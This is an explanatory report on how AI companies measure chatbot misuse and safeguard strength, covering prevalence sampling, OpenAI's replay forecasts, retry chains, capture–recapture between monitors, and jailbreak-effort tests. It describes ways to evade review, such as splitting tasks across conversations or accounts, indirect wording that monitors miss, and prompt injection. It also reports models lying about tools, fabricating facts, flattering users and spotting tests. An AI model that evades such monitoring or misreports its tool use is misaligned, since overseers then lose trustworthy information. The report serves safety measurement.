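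Better measurement could also be mistaken for better enforcement. In March 2026, Meta announced that its next reports would use AI tools to help measure prevalence. The next *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) shows the prevalence of nudity on Facebook falling from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta credits to language models that closed gaps in enforcement. That may be right, but if the labelling changed in the same period, the change could explain some of the drop. A company can separate the two effects by having the old and new labellers review the same sample.

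New rules have a similar effect. YouTube tightened its policy on online gambling in early 2025, and Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* records a slight rise in the Violative View Rate as a result.

### What a sampled conversation can't show

Reviewers often can't tell what a user intends, so a company that wants a consistent rate should count answers that give dangerous help. It has to accept that the count will include answers to some legitimate users and leave out misusers whose requests look ordinary.

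Users can also split a task over several conversations that each look innocent. If someone uses five conversations and the company reviews 1% of all conversations at random, the chance that all five enter the sample is one in ten billion, and even then the reviewer would have to notice that they belong together. *GPT-5.6*, OpenAI's safety document for the model of that name, describes automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across conversations. A company can also look for such patterns by randomly sampling accounts instead of conversations and reviewing each account's full history, but this doesn't help if the user has spread the task over five accounts.

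Privacy rules can exclude part of the traffic from review. If a company may not read conversations from certain business customers, a random sample of the rest gives no information about those customers. Suppose the excluded part is 20% of traffic and the prevalence in the rest is 0.01%. Based on this data alone, the overall prevalence could be anything from 0.008% to just over 20%. The top of that range is absurdly high, but the company would need other evidence to rule out less extreme values. If misusers learn which services are exempt and move there, the measured rate falls with no reduction in harm.

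### Messages, conversations or users

The same behaviour can produce very different rates depending on what the company counts. Suppose 1,000 users each have 20 conversations in a week and send five messages in each.

| | Share of messages | Share of conversations | Share of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten users send one harmful message each | 0.01% | 0.05% | 1% |
| One user sends ten, in two conversations | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
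| Ten users send five each, in one conversation per user | 0.05% | 0.05% | 1% |

The first two rows have the same message rate, although one describes ten misusers and the other a single persistent one. From the first row to the third, the message rate rises fivefold because people retry, while the number of misusers stays the same. A rate per user measures how many people misuse the model, except that one person can have several accounts. It also depends on the period, since more users will send at least one harmful message in a month than in a week.

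Social platforms count views because one post can reach millions of people. Usually only one person reads a chatbot's answer, but that person may use it to harm many others. Schultz's formula for total impact multiplies the number of views by the harm per view, but Schultz concedes that Facebook can't compare different kinds of harm numerically. If an AI company combined insults and help with biological weapons in one rate, that rate would mostly measure insults.

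An average can also hide harm to a small group. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* reports a watchdog's finding that hateful comments aimed at US lawmakers rose from 6,900 to more than 30,000 after Meta changed its policies. According to The Star's *Watchdog* (2026), a Meta spokesman replied that the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase throughout 2025. Both could be right, because 30,000 comments are a tiny part of what people see on Facebook, and lawmakers could receive over four times as much abuse without noticeably changing the overall rate.

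### The rates that AI companies publish

OpenAI has published prevalence figures for users in distress, which concern vulnerable people more than misuse. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives these estimates:

| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |
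| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Of the two suicide figures, the message rate includes implicit signs and the user rate only explicit ones. OpenAI warns that the estimates may change materially as its definitions and methods develop. It gives no margins of error and doesn't explain how it sampled the conversations. Judging from a footnote, it seems to have used a detection system and accepted some false positives to catch more cases. When clinicians rated the model's answers in such conversations, they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so expert labels for hard cases are uncertain too.

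Anthropic reports that an automatic classifier found sycophancy by Claude, such as excessive praise or giving in when challenged, in 9% of conversations where people asked for personal guidance (quoted in Willison, 2026). The share was 38% for conversations about spirituality and 25% for those about relationships. Users have little reason to hide these subjects from a classifier, so these rates are easier to measure than rates of misuse.

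The companies mostly publish counts for misuse rather than rates. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the US clearinghouse for child exploitation in the first half of 2026, but not the number of users or conversations they came from. The safety document for GPT-5.5 estimates what share of the model's outputs would be unsafe, but this estimate is a forecast from earlier conversations and doesn't account for the company's other safeguards.

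Outsiders have few ways to check any of this. In MIT Media Lab's *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*, the computer scientist Anka Reuel says that no independent source exists to corroborate the companies' usage figures. Reuel co-leads the AI Observatory, which combines seven datasets of conversations that users agreed to share. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* describes how, in early 2026, the company let three outside institutions run their own studies of Claude conversations. The researchers write the questions, and Claude answers them by reading a sample of conversations, so the studies will also miss any harmful request that Claude doesn't recognise as harmful.

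## Can replaying old conversations predict how often a new model will misbehave?

A random sample of a model's conversations can show how it behaves only after people have started using it. To get an estimate before release, a company can have the new model answer old conversations, a method called replay. Those conversations took place before anyone could adapt to the new model, so comparing them with later ones also shows how much the traffic has changed. In OpenAI's tests, replay was usually right about which kinds of bad answers would become much more or less common, but overall it was no more accurate than assuming that nothing would change.

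### How a replay works

OpenAI calls its version Deployment Simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next answer.
3. Search the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
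4. Have another AI model grade each answer, and use the share that breaks a rule as the forecast.
5. After release, grade a sample of the new model's real answers in the same way and compare.

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four releases: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content or advice, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine concern the model's own conduct, such as inventing the result of a web search.

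The forecast, like a rate from a random sample, doesn't depend on a monitor's flags. Replay also makes it harder for a model to recognise a test and behave better than usual because of it. When the researchers had GPT-5.2 sort conversations into tests and real use, it labelled 5.4% of the real conversations and 5.1% of the replayed ones as tests. For ordinary safety and ability tests, the figure was at least 98.9%.

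### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI already had another way to compare models before release, a set of "challenging prompts" taken from real conversations that earlier models had handled badly. Both methods covered nine categories of harmful content at three releases, for 27 cases in total. In 13 of them, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 of those 13 cases, and the challenging prompts did so in 7.

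Extremism accounts for three of the challenging prompts' six failures. None of the models gave a bad answer to the extremism prompts, so those prompts predicted no change each time. Without extremism, replay was right in 9 of 10 cases and the challenging prompts in 7 of 10. In the 14 cases where the rate changed less, replay was right eight times and the challenging prompts nine times, which is little better than guessing.

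GPT-5.4 was the main test because the researchers finalized their forecasts for it before looking at the outcomes. The table gives some of the results per 100,000 answers. "Calculator hacking" means using a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
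| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay was more accurate than assuming no change from GPT-5.2's rates in only 11 of the 20 categories, and its average score was slightly worse. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. Grouping the categories this way makes replay look better, because the first group includes only categories where the no-change forecast was wrong by at least that factor. A company can't know in advance which categories will change that much.

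Two other results are also weaker evidence for replay than they seem. Across the three releases, the correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some kinds of misbehaviour are about a hundred times as common as others, and any forecast that takes this into account will correlate with the actual rates. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) also reports a median error of 1.5 times, equivalent to forecasting 15 or 6.67 when the true rate is 10. In the published GPT-5.4 figures, reusing GPT-5.2's rates does about as well as replay on both measures. The correlation works out at 0.87 for the reused rates and 0.88 for replay, and the median error is about 1.5 times for both.

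OpenAI registered one set of GPT-5.4 forecasts before the model's release. After release, it improved its simulation and registered a second set, still without looking at the outcomes. Once they had seen the outcomes, the researchers corrected two mistakes in the figures they were comparing replay with. Both corrections made replay look worse, and the number of categories in which it beat the challenging prompts fell from eight of nine to six.

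### Why hard prompts age

OpenAI introduced the challenging prompts because its models scored so well on an older set of tests that the scores no longer showed much progress. But a model's answers vary by chance, so some of the new prompts probably entered the set because of one unlucky answer, and the same model would do better on them the second time. Developers also try to fix known failures. A new model can therefore improve on the prompts that earlier models failed while doing worse in ordinary conversations.

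Something like this happened with GPT-5.2. OpenAI reported at release that the model generally did as well as or better than GPT-5.1 on the challenging prompts. For sexual content, the share of unsafe answers to those prompts fell from 6.6% to 3.9%, but the rate in real conversations rose by two-thirds.

A score can also get worse for reasons unrelated to harm. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the share of safe answers to the hate prompts fell from 94.3% to 86.8% between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. The company traced the drop to requests to translate text containing disallowed content. Its rules allow such translations. In August 2026, OpenAI tested an updated GPT-5.6 Sol on simulated users in distress. The share of safe answers about self-harm was 90.1%, down from 96.7% for the model it replaced, but experiments with real users showed no increase in bad answers. OpenAI planned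 to investigate the discrepancy.

### How much the conversations changed

A replay forecast can be wrong because people talk to the new model differently, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the real product. To separate the two causes, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after release:

forecast / actual rate = (forecast / own-conversation rate) × (own-conversation rate / actual rate)

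The first ratio on the right has the same model and simulation in its numerator and denominator, so it shows the effect of changed conversations. The second compares the simulation with the real product on the same kind of conversations.

For GPT-5.4, changes in the conversations alone would have made the predictions wrong by a factor of at most about 2.5. The largest errors, including the 21-fold one for calculator hacking, came mainly from the simulation. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the simulation generated answers with different software from the live product, a problem they have since fixed.

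The 2.5 is relevant to rewording. In the earlier illustration, most people with harmful requests switched from blunt to indirect wording, and the model's harmful answers rose from about 690 in January to 3,730 in February. A forecast based on January's conversations would be too low by a factor of 5.4. The GPT-5.4 results are therefore evidence against a shift that large in the conversations OpenAI sampled, unless something else offset it or the grader missed the softened requests. Only the eleven content categories test for such a shift, because users have little reason to disguise a request that leads the model to lie about its tools.

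Much older conversations also gave usable forecasts. When Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024, their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. Using the WildChat forecasts to choose the better of two models gave the right answer 64% of the time. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested five models in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* and found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11, so individual forecasts could still be far off. The errors were much larger for misbehaviour involving tool use, which is rare in WildChat's short chats.

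The forecasts may have worked because misbehavior rates depend more on the model than on the mix of requests. The simplest explanation would be that ordinary use changes slowly, but WildChat is very different from current ChatGPT traffic. About two-thirds of the conversations in the sample had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

In the typical category, rates also varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. Some of this variation may be chance, and OpenAI also changed the standing instructions it gives the models. Williams and colleagues suggest that forecasts would improve if they used only the most recent conversations, though this would help less if traffic were very stable.

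### The forecasts that missed

For GPT-5.2, replay predicted a fall in both sexual content and help with violent wrongdoing. Sexual content instead rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 answers, and help with violent wrongdoing rose from 19.7 to 24.9. The challenging prompts had also pointed to a fall in both.

Williams and colleagues don't separate the causes of these two misses. It seems possible to do so from their published rates, because the comparison with GPT-5.4 includes a second replay of GPT-5.2, apparently on its own conversations. All rates below are per 100,000 answers.

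| | GPT-5.1, actual | GPT-5.2 on GPT-5.1's conversations (the forecast) | GPT-5.2 on its own conversations | GPT-5.2, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 53.0 | 37.8 | 100.3 | 88.7 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 19.7 | 6.2 | 26.2 | 24.9 |
| Hate | 38.0 | 27.6 | 14.3 | 17.8 |
| Harassment | 70.4 | 29.2 | 37.6 | 56.0 |

If the fourth column is what it appears to be, the simulation was fairly accurate in both categories where the forecast missed, and the conversations had changed. That change multiplied the rate by 2.7 for sexual content and 4.2 for violent wrongdoing, so the factor of 2.5 found for GPT-5.4 isn't a general upper limit. In all nine content categories, replaying GPT-5.2 on its own conversations came closer to the actual rate than the forecast did. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the two replays for violent wrongdoing, since their rates correspond to about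 12 and 52 harmful answers in 200,000 conversations. A change to the simulation between the two replays could still explain part of the gap.

The conversations may have changed because people were asking for different things, not because users had learned to get around refusals. The GPT-5.1 conversations ended in early December, while the GPT-5.2 ones ran through the holidays to the end of January.

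The conversations also contain the old model's answers. Suppose GPT-5.1 refuses to begin a sexual story and the user changes the subject. Replaying that conversation gives GPT-5.2 little opportunity to write anything explicit. In a real conversation, GPT-5.2 might agree to a mild opening, and the user might then ask for more. The user would be responding to the model's answer without planning to evade its safeguards.

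The forecasts for hate fit this explanation. The actual rate rose by a factor of 3.3 with GPT-5.1, fell by a factor of 2.1 with GPT-5.2 and rose by a factor of 2.2 with GPT-5.4. Replay got the direction right each time but predicted factors of only 1.7, 1.4 and 1.8. It would underestimate the changes like this if a more permissive model draws users further into hateful conversations and a stricter one cuts them short. However, Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve their estimates in preliminary experiments. That counts against the explanation, although simulated users may not press for more as real ones do.

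### Misuse that a replay can miss

The GPT-5.4 outcomes come from a two-week period that began seven days after release, so users who take months to learn how to evade the safeguards would barely affect them. A company could look for this slower learning by replaying each month's conversations with one unchanged model. If the simulation and the grader also stayed the same, any rise in the model's rate of harmful answers would have to come from the conversations.

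The sample also leaves out places a careful misuser might go. OpenAI used conversations only from people who let it use their data to improve its models. It excluded temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, its coding product and the API, which other companies' software uses to access the models. The outcomes had the same exclusions, so a forecast could prove accurate even if misusers had moved to temporary chats.

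The method also can't measure most rare misuse. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure anything less common than one in 200,000 messages. None of the 20 categories is specifically about biological weapons or hacking, the areas where OpenAI uses its most elaborate monitors.

The grader, like the labellers in the previous section, can also miss softly worded misuse. The researchers used the same grading instructions before and after release. This makes the comparison fair, but it also means the forecast and the outcome could both be too low and still agree closely.

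Forecasts for different releases can't be reliably compared when the forecasting method changes between them. The GPT-5.5 document forecast that about 56 of every 100,000 answers would break the harassment rules, while OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found no significant difference in harassment when it ran both models through the newer simulation, even though the second figure is 85% lower. The newer simulation reproduces the real product better, with a median error of 1.2 times, but OpenAI had changed so much that it couldn't fairly check the GPT-5.5 forecasts against what happened after release.

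Coding agents are harder to replay because they edit files and contact other systems, and letting an unreleased model do that for real could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another model imitate the files and services. When that model had access to the original code and records of earlier results, a model acting as judge mistook the imitation for the real session 49.5% of the time, about as often as if it were guessing. All of these sessions came from OpenAI employees, so they can be used to measure how often an agent oversteps its instructions during normal work, but not how it responds to people trying to misuse it.

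## What can be learned from repeated attempts and from deliberate tests?

A replay scores one answer at a time, so it can't show how often a persistent user eventually gets harmful help. To measure that, a company can group one user's attempts at the same goal into a retry chain and count chains instead of requests. It can also attack its own safeguards and record how often, or how soon, they fail. Chains reflect what real users do, but the company loses track of a chain when the user leaves or changes accounts. Deliberate tests avoid that problem but don't show how many users are trying to get past the safeguards.

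### Measuring a retry chain

A company can record three things about its chains:

- **First-attempt refusal:** the share of chains in which the model refuses the first request.
- **Success within k attempts:** the share of chains with at least one harmful answer in the first k attempts.
- **Attempts until the end:** how many attempts the user makes before succeeding or giving up, and which of the two happened.

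Suppose the model refuses 70% of harmful requests and each attempt is independent of the last. Then

success within k attempts = 1 − 0.7ᵏ

Someone who keeps trying has a 30% chance of success on the first attempt, 51% within two attempts, 66% within three and 76% within four.

Many people don't keep trying. In the next table, 8,000 people each have one harmful goal, half of the people refused on each attempt leave, and nobody makes more than four attempts.

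| Attempt | People who try | Succeed | Refused, then leave | Refused, then try again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,000 | 2,400 | 2,800 | 2,800 |
| 2 | 2,800 | 840 | 980 | 980 |
| 3 | 980 | 294 | 343 | 343 |
| 4 | 343 | 103 | 240 | – |

Of all the users, 3,637 succeeded, or 45%. This correctly measures how many people got harmful help from this service, but it makes the safeguard look much stronger against persistence than it is. Statisticians call the 4,123 chains that ended early "censored", because nobody knows whether those users would have succeeded by the fourth attempt. Leaving these chains out is even more misleading. Of the chains that ended in success or four refusals, 94% ended in success, because most people heading for four refusals left before the fourth.

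Medical researchers have the same problem when patients drop out of a trial, and they often use the Kaplan–Meier method. It multiplies together the shares refused at each attempt, counting only the people who made that attempt. Here, 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.24, so 24% would be refused all four times and 76% would succeed.

The method gets the right answer because the people who left had the same chances as those who stayed. Suppose instead that half the users succeed on 50% of attempts and the other half on 10%. The model still refuses 70% of first attempts, and 64% of users would succeed if everyone kept trying for up to four attempts. If the less skilled half leaves after one refusal, the method gives 91%. If the more skilled half leaves, perhaps for another service, it gives 49%. With no assumption about the people who left, the data in the table show only that between 45% and 97% of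 users would have succeeded.

The average chain length is hard to interpret without knowing how chains ended. It is 1.5 attempts in the table, but it would also be about 1.5 if two-thirds of attempts succeeded and nobody gave up.

### How a refusal affects the next attempt

Real attempts aren't independent of each other. *Same Request, Different Boundary* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) introduced 3R-Bench, a set of 150 cybersecurity questions that people had asked online. One experiment gave eight models 50 ambiguous questions that either an attacker or a defender might ask. Each model received each question alone, after a conversation in which it had apparently refused the same question twice, and after one in which it had apparently answered it twice.

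The models complied 75.3% of the time when they received the question alone, 57.8% after the refusals and 81.0% after the answers. These figures count a block by the provider as non-compliance. The paper's headline figures, 62.0% after refusals and 85.1% after answers, leave out pairs in which the provider blocked either request.

So someone who repeats a refused request in the same conversation is less likely to succeed than the independence formula assumes. In a smaller repeat of the experiment, refusals again lowered compliance, from 93.0% to 74.3%, but earlier answers didn't raise compliance above the direct rate. The effect of refusals varied a lot by model. GLM-5 complied with 38 of the 50 questions when asked directly and 19 after refusals, while Qwen3-Next complied with 48 and 46.

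Yang and colleagues wrote the earlier exchanges themselves and left the final question unchanged, so the experiment doesn't cover users who reword. Complying with an ambiguous question also isn't necessarily a failure. Even so, several refusals in one conversation are weaker evidence of a strict model than the same number in separate conversations, because the first may have helped cause the rest. A user who opens a new chat removes those refusals from the model's input, and probably gets something closer to a first attempt. A company should calculate success within k attempts from the observed chains of attempts, and record which attempts came from the same conversation.

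### When the company loses track of the user

When someone switches accounts, the logs record their repeated attempts as single attempts by different users. Suppose all 8,000 people in the example keep going until they succeed or have made four attempts, using a new account for each attempt. The logs would show 20,264 users who each made one request, with a 30% success rate, even though 76% of the 8,000 people succeeded.

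The company can link accounts that share a device or payment card, but links based on weaker evidence can group strangers together. If it treats everyone on a university network as one person, one student's success may appear to end another student's chain of attempts.

Rewording can break a chain even when the user stays on one account. The company has to recognise that two requests have the same goal, and it is most likely to miss the softened request that finally works. It would then record a success as a user giving up. If that happened to everyone in the table who succeeded after a refusal, the company would fail to count 1,237 successes and the measured success rate would fall from 45% to 30%. Chains built by a system that relies on blunt wording therefore have the same weakness as flags.

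### Estimating what two detectors both missed

Two detectors can give an estimate of how many harmful conversations neither of them found. The method, capture–recapture, comes from counting animals. Ecologists catch and mark some fish, release them, and later check what share of a second catch has marks. For two detectors, A and B,

estimated total = (found by A × found by B) / found by both

Suppose a monitor finds 600 harmful conversations, investigators find 500, and 300 are on both lists. The monitor found 300 of the investigators' 500, which suggests its recall is 60%. The 600 conversations it found would then be 60% of the total, so the total would be 1,000. The two lists contain 800 different conversations, which leaves about 200 that both missed.

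This works only if finding a conversation with one detector doesn't make the other more or less likely to find it. Indirect wording breaks that condition because it can hide a conversation from both detectors. In the next example, the number of harmful conversations stays at 2,000. Detector A finds 60% of the blunt ones and 10% of the indirect ones, and detector B finds 50% and 10%.

| | January | February |
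|---|---|---|
| Blunt conversations | 1,800 | 600 |
| Indirect conversations | 200 | 1,400 |
| Found by A | 1,100 | 500 |
| Found by B | 920 | 440 |
| Found by both | 542 | 194 |
| Estimated total | 1,870 | 1,130 |

The estimate falls by 39% although the true number hasn't changed. Both detectors mostly find the blunt conversations, so their lists overlap more than they would by chance, and a large overlap looks like high recall. Conversations that neither detector could find would add nothing to the estimate. Karne's monitors often shared blind spots, so two text monitors are a poor choice for the method.

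Applying the formula separately to each kind of wording would correct the estimate in this example, giving 600 blunt and 1,400 indirect conversations in February. But the company would have to know which feature causes both detectors to miss the same conversations, and the indirect estimate would depend on only 14 conversations that both detectors found.

Other mistakes raise the estimate. Two detectors rarely make the same false alarms, so counting unconfirmed flags lengthens both lists without adding much to the overlap. The overlap also shrinks if the first detector gets an account banned before the second has scanned it. Unless the harm is very rare, a random sample is the best second detector, because a conversation's wording doesn't affect whether it is sampled.

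### Fixed lists and refreshed wordings

Deliberate tests don't require the company to find misusers. The simplest ones repeat a fixed list. AI Watchman, the fortnightly audit by Dai and colleagues described in the first section, covers 421 social and political topics. It also tests DeepSeek, a Chinese model, in English and Chinese. The audit confirmed OpenAI's announcement that GPT-5 would refuse less than earlier models. It also found that DeepSeek often refused topics censored in China, while OpenAI's models did not.

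A fixed list of harmful requests becomes less informative as users change their wording. In the earlier illustration, a test that kept January's mix of wordings would still put Llama Guard 3's recall at 86% in February, when its recall on live traffic was 39%.

To measure current recall, the company can keep the goals on its list but update their wordings each month with ones that reviewers find in random samples and testers have recently discovered. It should also keep the old list, because running the same monitor on both lists shows how the new wordings affect recall.

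OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a similar combination of retested jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and attacks from the company's latest automated attackers. On OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra's release, OpenAI also used attackers that read the model's answers and adjust over several turns. The model passes at a budget of n attempts only if it avoids unsafe help in all n, so its failure rate is the same as the attackers' rate of success within n attempts.

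Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, measured repeated attempts at prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file to redirect an AI agent. It estimated that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in 8.5% of scenarios with Astra and 27.0% with Sol. These attackers aren't the model's own users, but the figures show how a company can report repeated attempts without treating each one as independent.

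A refreshed test needs several wordings for each goal. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 harmful questions, without trying to defeat any safeguard. Rewording a question could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one question put to Phi-4, a small open-weight model, the estimated chance was below one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. The worst of 25 rewordings exaggerates the typical change, but a test with only one wording could have used either version.

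Even with a good set of wordings, the company can only guess how often real misusers choose each one. If its testers prefer elaborate attacks and the misusers mostly make polite requests, the measured recall will be the recall on the testers' traffic, not on real misuse.

### The effort needed to defeat a safeguard

Another kind of test measures how long skilled attackers need to get past safeguards. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looks for universal jailbreaks, meaning attacks that work across many kinds of malicious request. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its testers had found one for every system they tried.

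Some systems had become much harder to defeat. AISI compared two leading systems, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, on biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to defeat the first and more than seven hours to defeat the second, about 40 times as long. The first attack used a publicly known weakness and the second was new, so part of the increase came from fixing the known weakness.

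The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI's team later got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes what appears to be the same test, in which the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. The six hours can't be compared directly with the seven for biology, because AISI often finds other subjects much easier to jailbreak.

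Effort can also be measured in money. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates what it would cost to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. It reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300, while the testers did not break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The results for those last two models are censored, like the record of a user who leaves after two attempts. They show that breaking the model would take more than the testers spent, but not how much more. An unclaimed bounty for a jailbreak is even harder to interpret, because the company may not know how many people tried or how hard they tried.

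These figures measure resistance, and misuse can rise even as resistance does. Seven hours of expert work would deter most casual users, but a well-funded group could easily supply it. The seven hours also cover only the first success. If the attacker publishes the method, the next person may need only minutes, until the company fixes the weakness. People who give up on a well-defended model can also switch to a weaker one. AISI found that some recent systems still fell to basic, widely available jailbreaks.

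Success in such a test also doesn't show how much harm would follow. AISI warns that its measure doesn't capture whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it.

### Failures too rare for an ordinary test

A model may give harmful answers so rarely that none appear in a normal test, but some will eventually appear across millions of users. Angell and colleagues asked five small open-weight models 313 harmful questions, without any jailbreak, and sampled 10,000 answers to each. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the questions, but at least one of its 10,000 sampled answers was harmful for 74.0%. For Olmo-3-7B, the shares were 0.3% and 17.9%.

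Which model appears safer can also depend on the number of attempts. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer questions than Qwen2.5-7B when the researchers took few samples, but to more questions after about 1,000 samples. A company that compares only first-attempt refusals could therefore pick the model that is less safe when users keep trying.

With so many samples, the grader has to be extremely accurate. If it wrongly labeled one answer in 10,000 as harmful, about 63% of questions would get at least one false alarm. The low result for Olmo suggests that the grader had a lower error rate than that, at least on Olmo's answers, but some of the 74% for Llama could still be grading errors.

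Sampling 10,000 answers to every question is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's activations to make a less safe version, sample answers from that version, and correct for the change:

estimated chance of harm = average of h(x) × p(x) / q(x)

Here x is a sampled answer, h(x) is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, p(x) is the chance that the real model would write it, and q(x) is the chance that the unsafe version would. Suppose the real model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 times and the unsafe version once in ten. Among 500 samples from the unsafe version, about 50 are harmful, and each is weighted by p(x)/q(x), which is roughly 0.001. The estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. 500 samples from the real model would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful answer.

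The method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It needs access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on the leading commercial models. It also tests one question at a time, without the monitors that a commercial product has.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, ask what will happen with far more prompts than anyone can test. They measure each prompt's chance p of producing a harmful answer and convert it to a score, −log(−log p). Among the riskiest prompts, the share scoring above any value ψ tends to follow a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

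log(share of prompts scoring above ψ) = aψ + b

The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores and extend the line. For example, suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 works once in a million attempts, and the riskiest in 1,000 works once in 10,000. The exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4, and on the extended line it falls by another third with every further tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The riskiest prompt in 10,000 would work about once in 460 attempts, and the riskiest in 100,000 about once in 60.

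Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models from 2024, with 100,000 generated prompts for each of 19 dangerous substances. They forecast the highest chance of harmful output from any single prompt in a larger set. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. To save computing time, most of these tests measured the chance that a model would produce one particular harmful sentence, a much narrower measure than the chance of any harmful answer. In a smaller experiment with full answers, 75% of the forecasts were right about whether the riskiest prompt would work more than half the time.

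Both papers assume that later prompts resemble the tested ones. Angell and colleagues also forecast the risk from unseen prompts, but they split their rewordings at random, so nearly every "unseen" prompt reworded a question that also appeared in the test set. Jones and colleagues accept that real adversaries may adapt to the model and leave that problem for later work. Such adaptation could make their forecasts much too low, because the forecasts are for prompts drawn at random. Someone who learns from each refusal, or copies a prompt that worked for somebody else, could reach the riskiest prompt in 100,000 after a few attempts.
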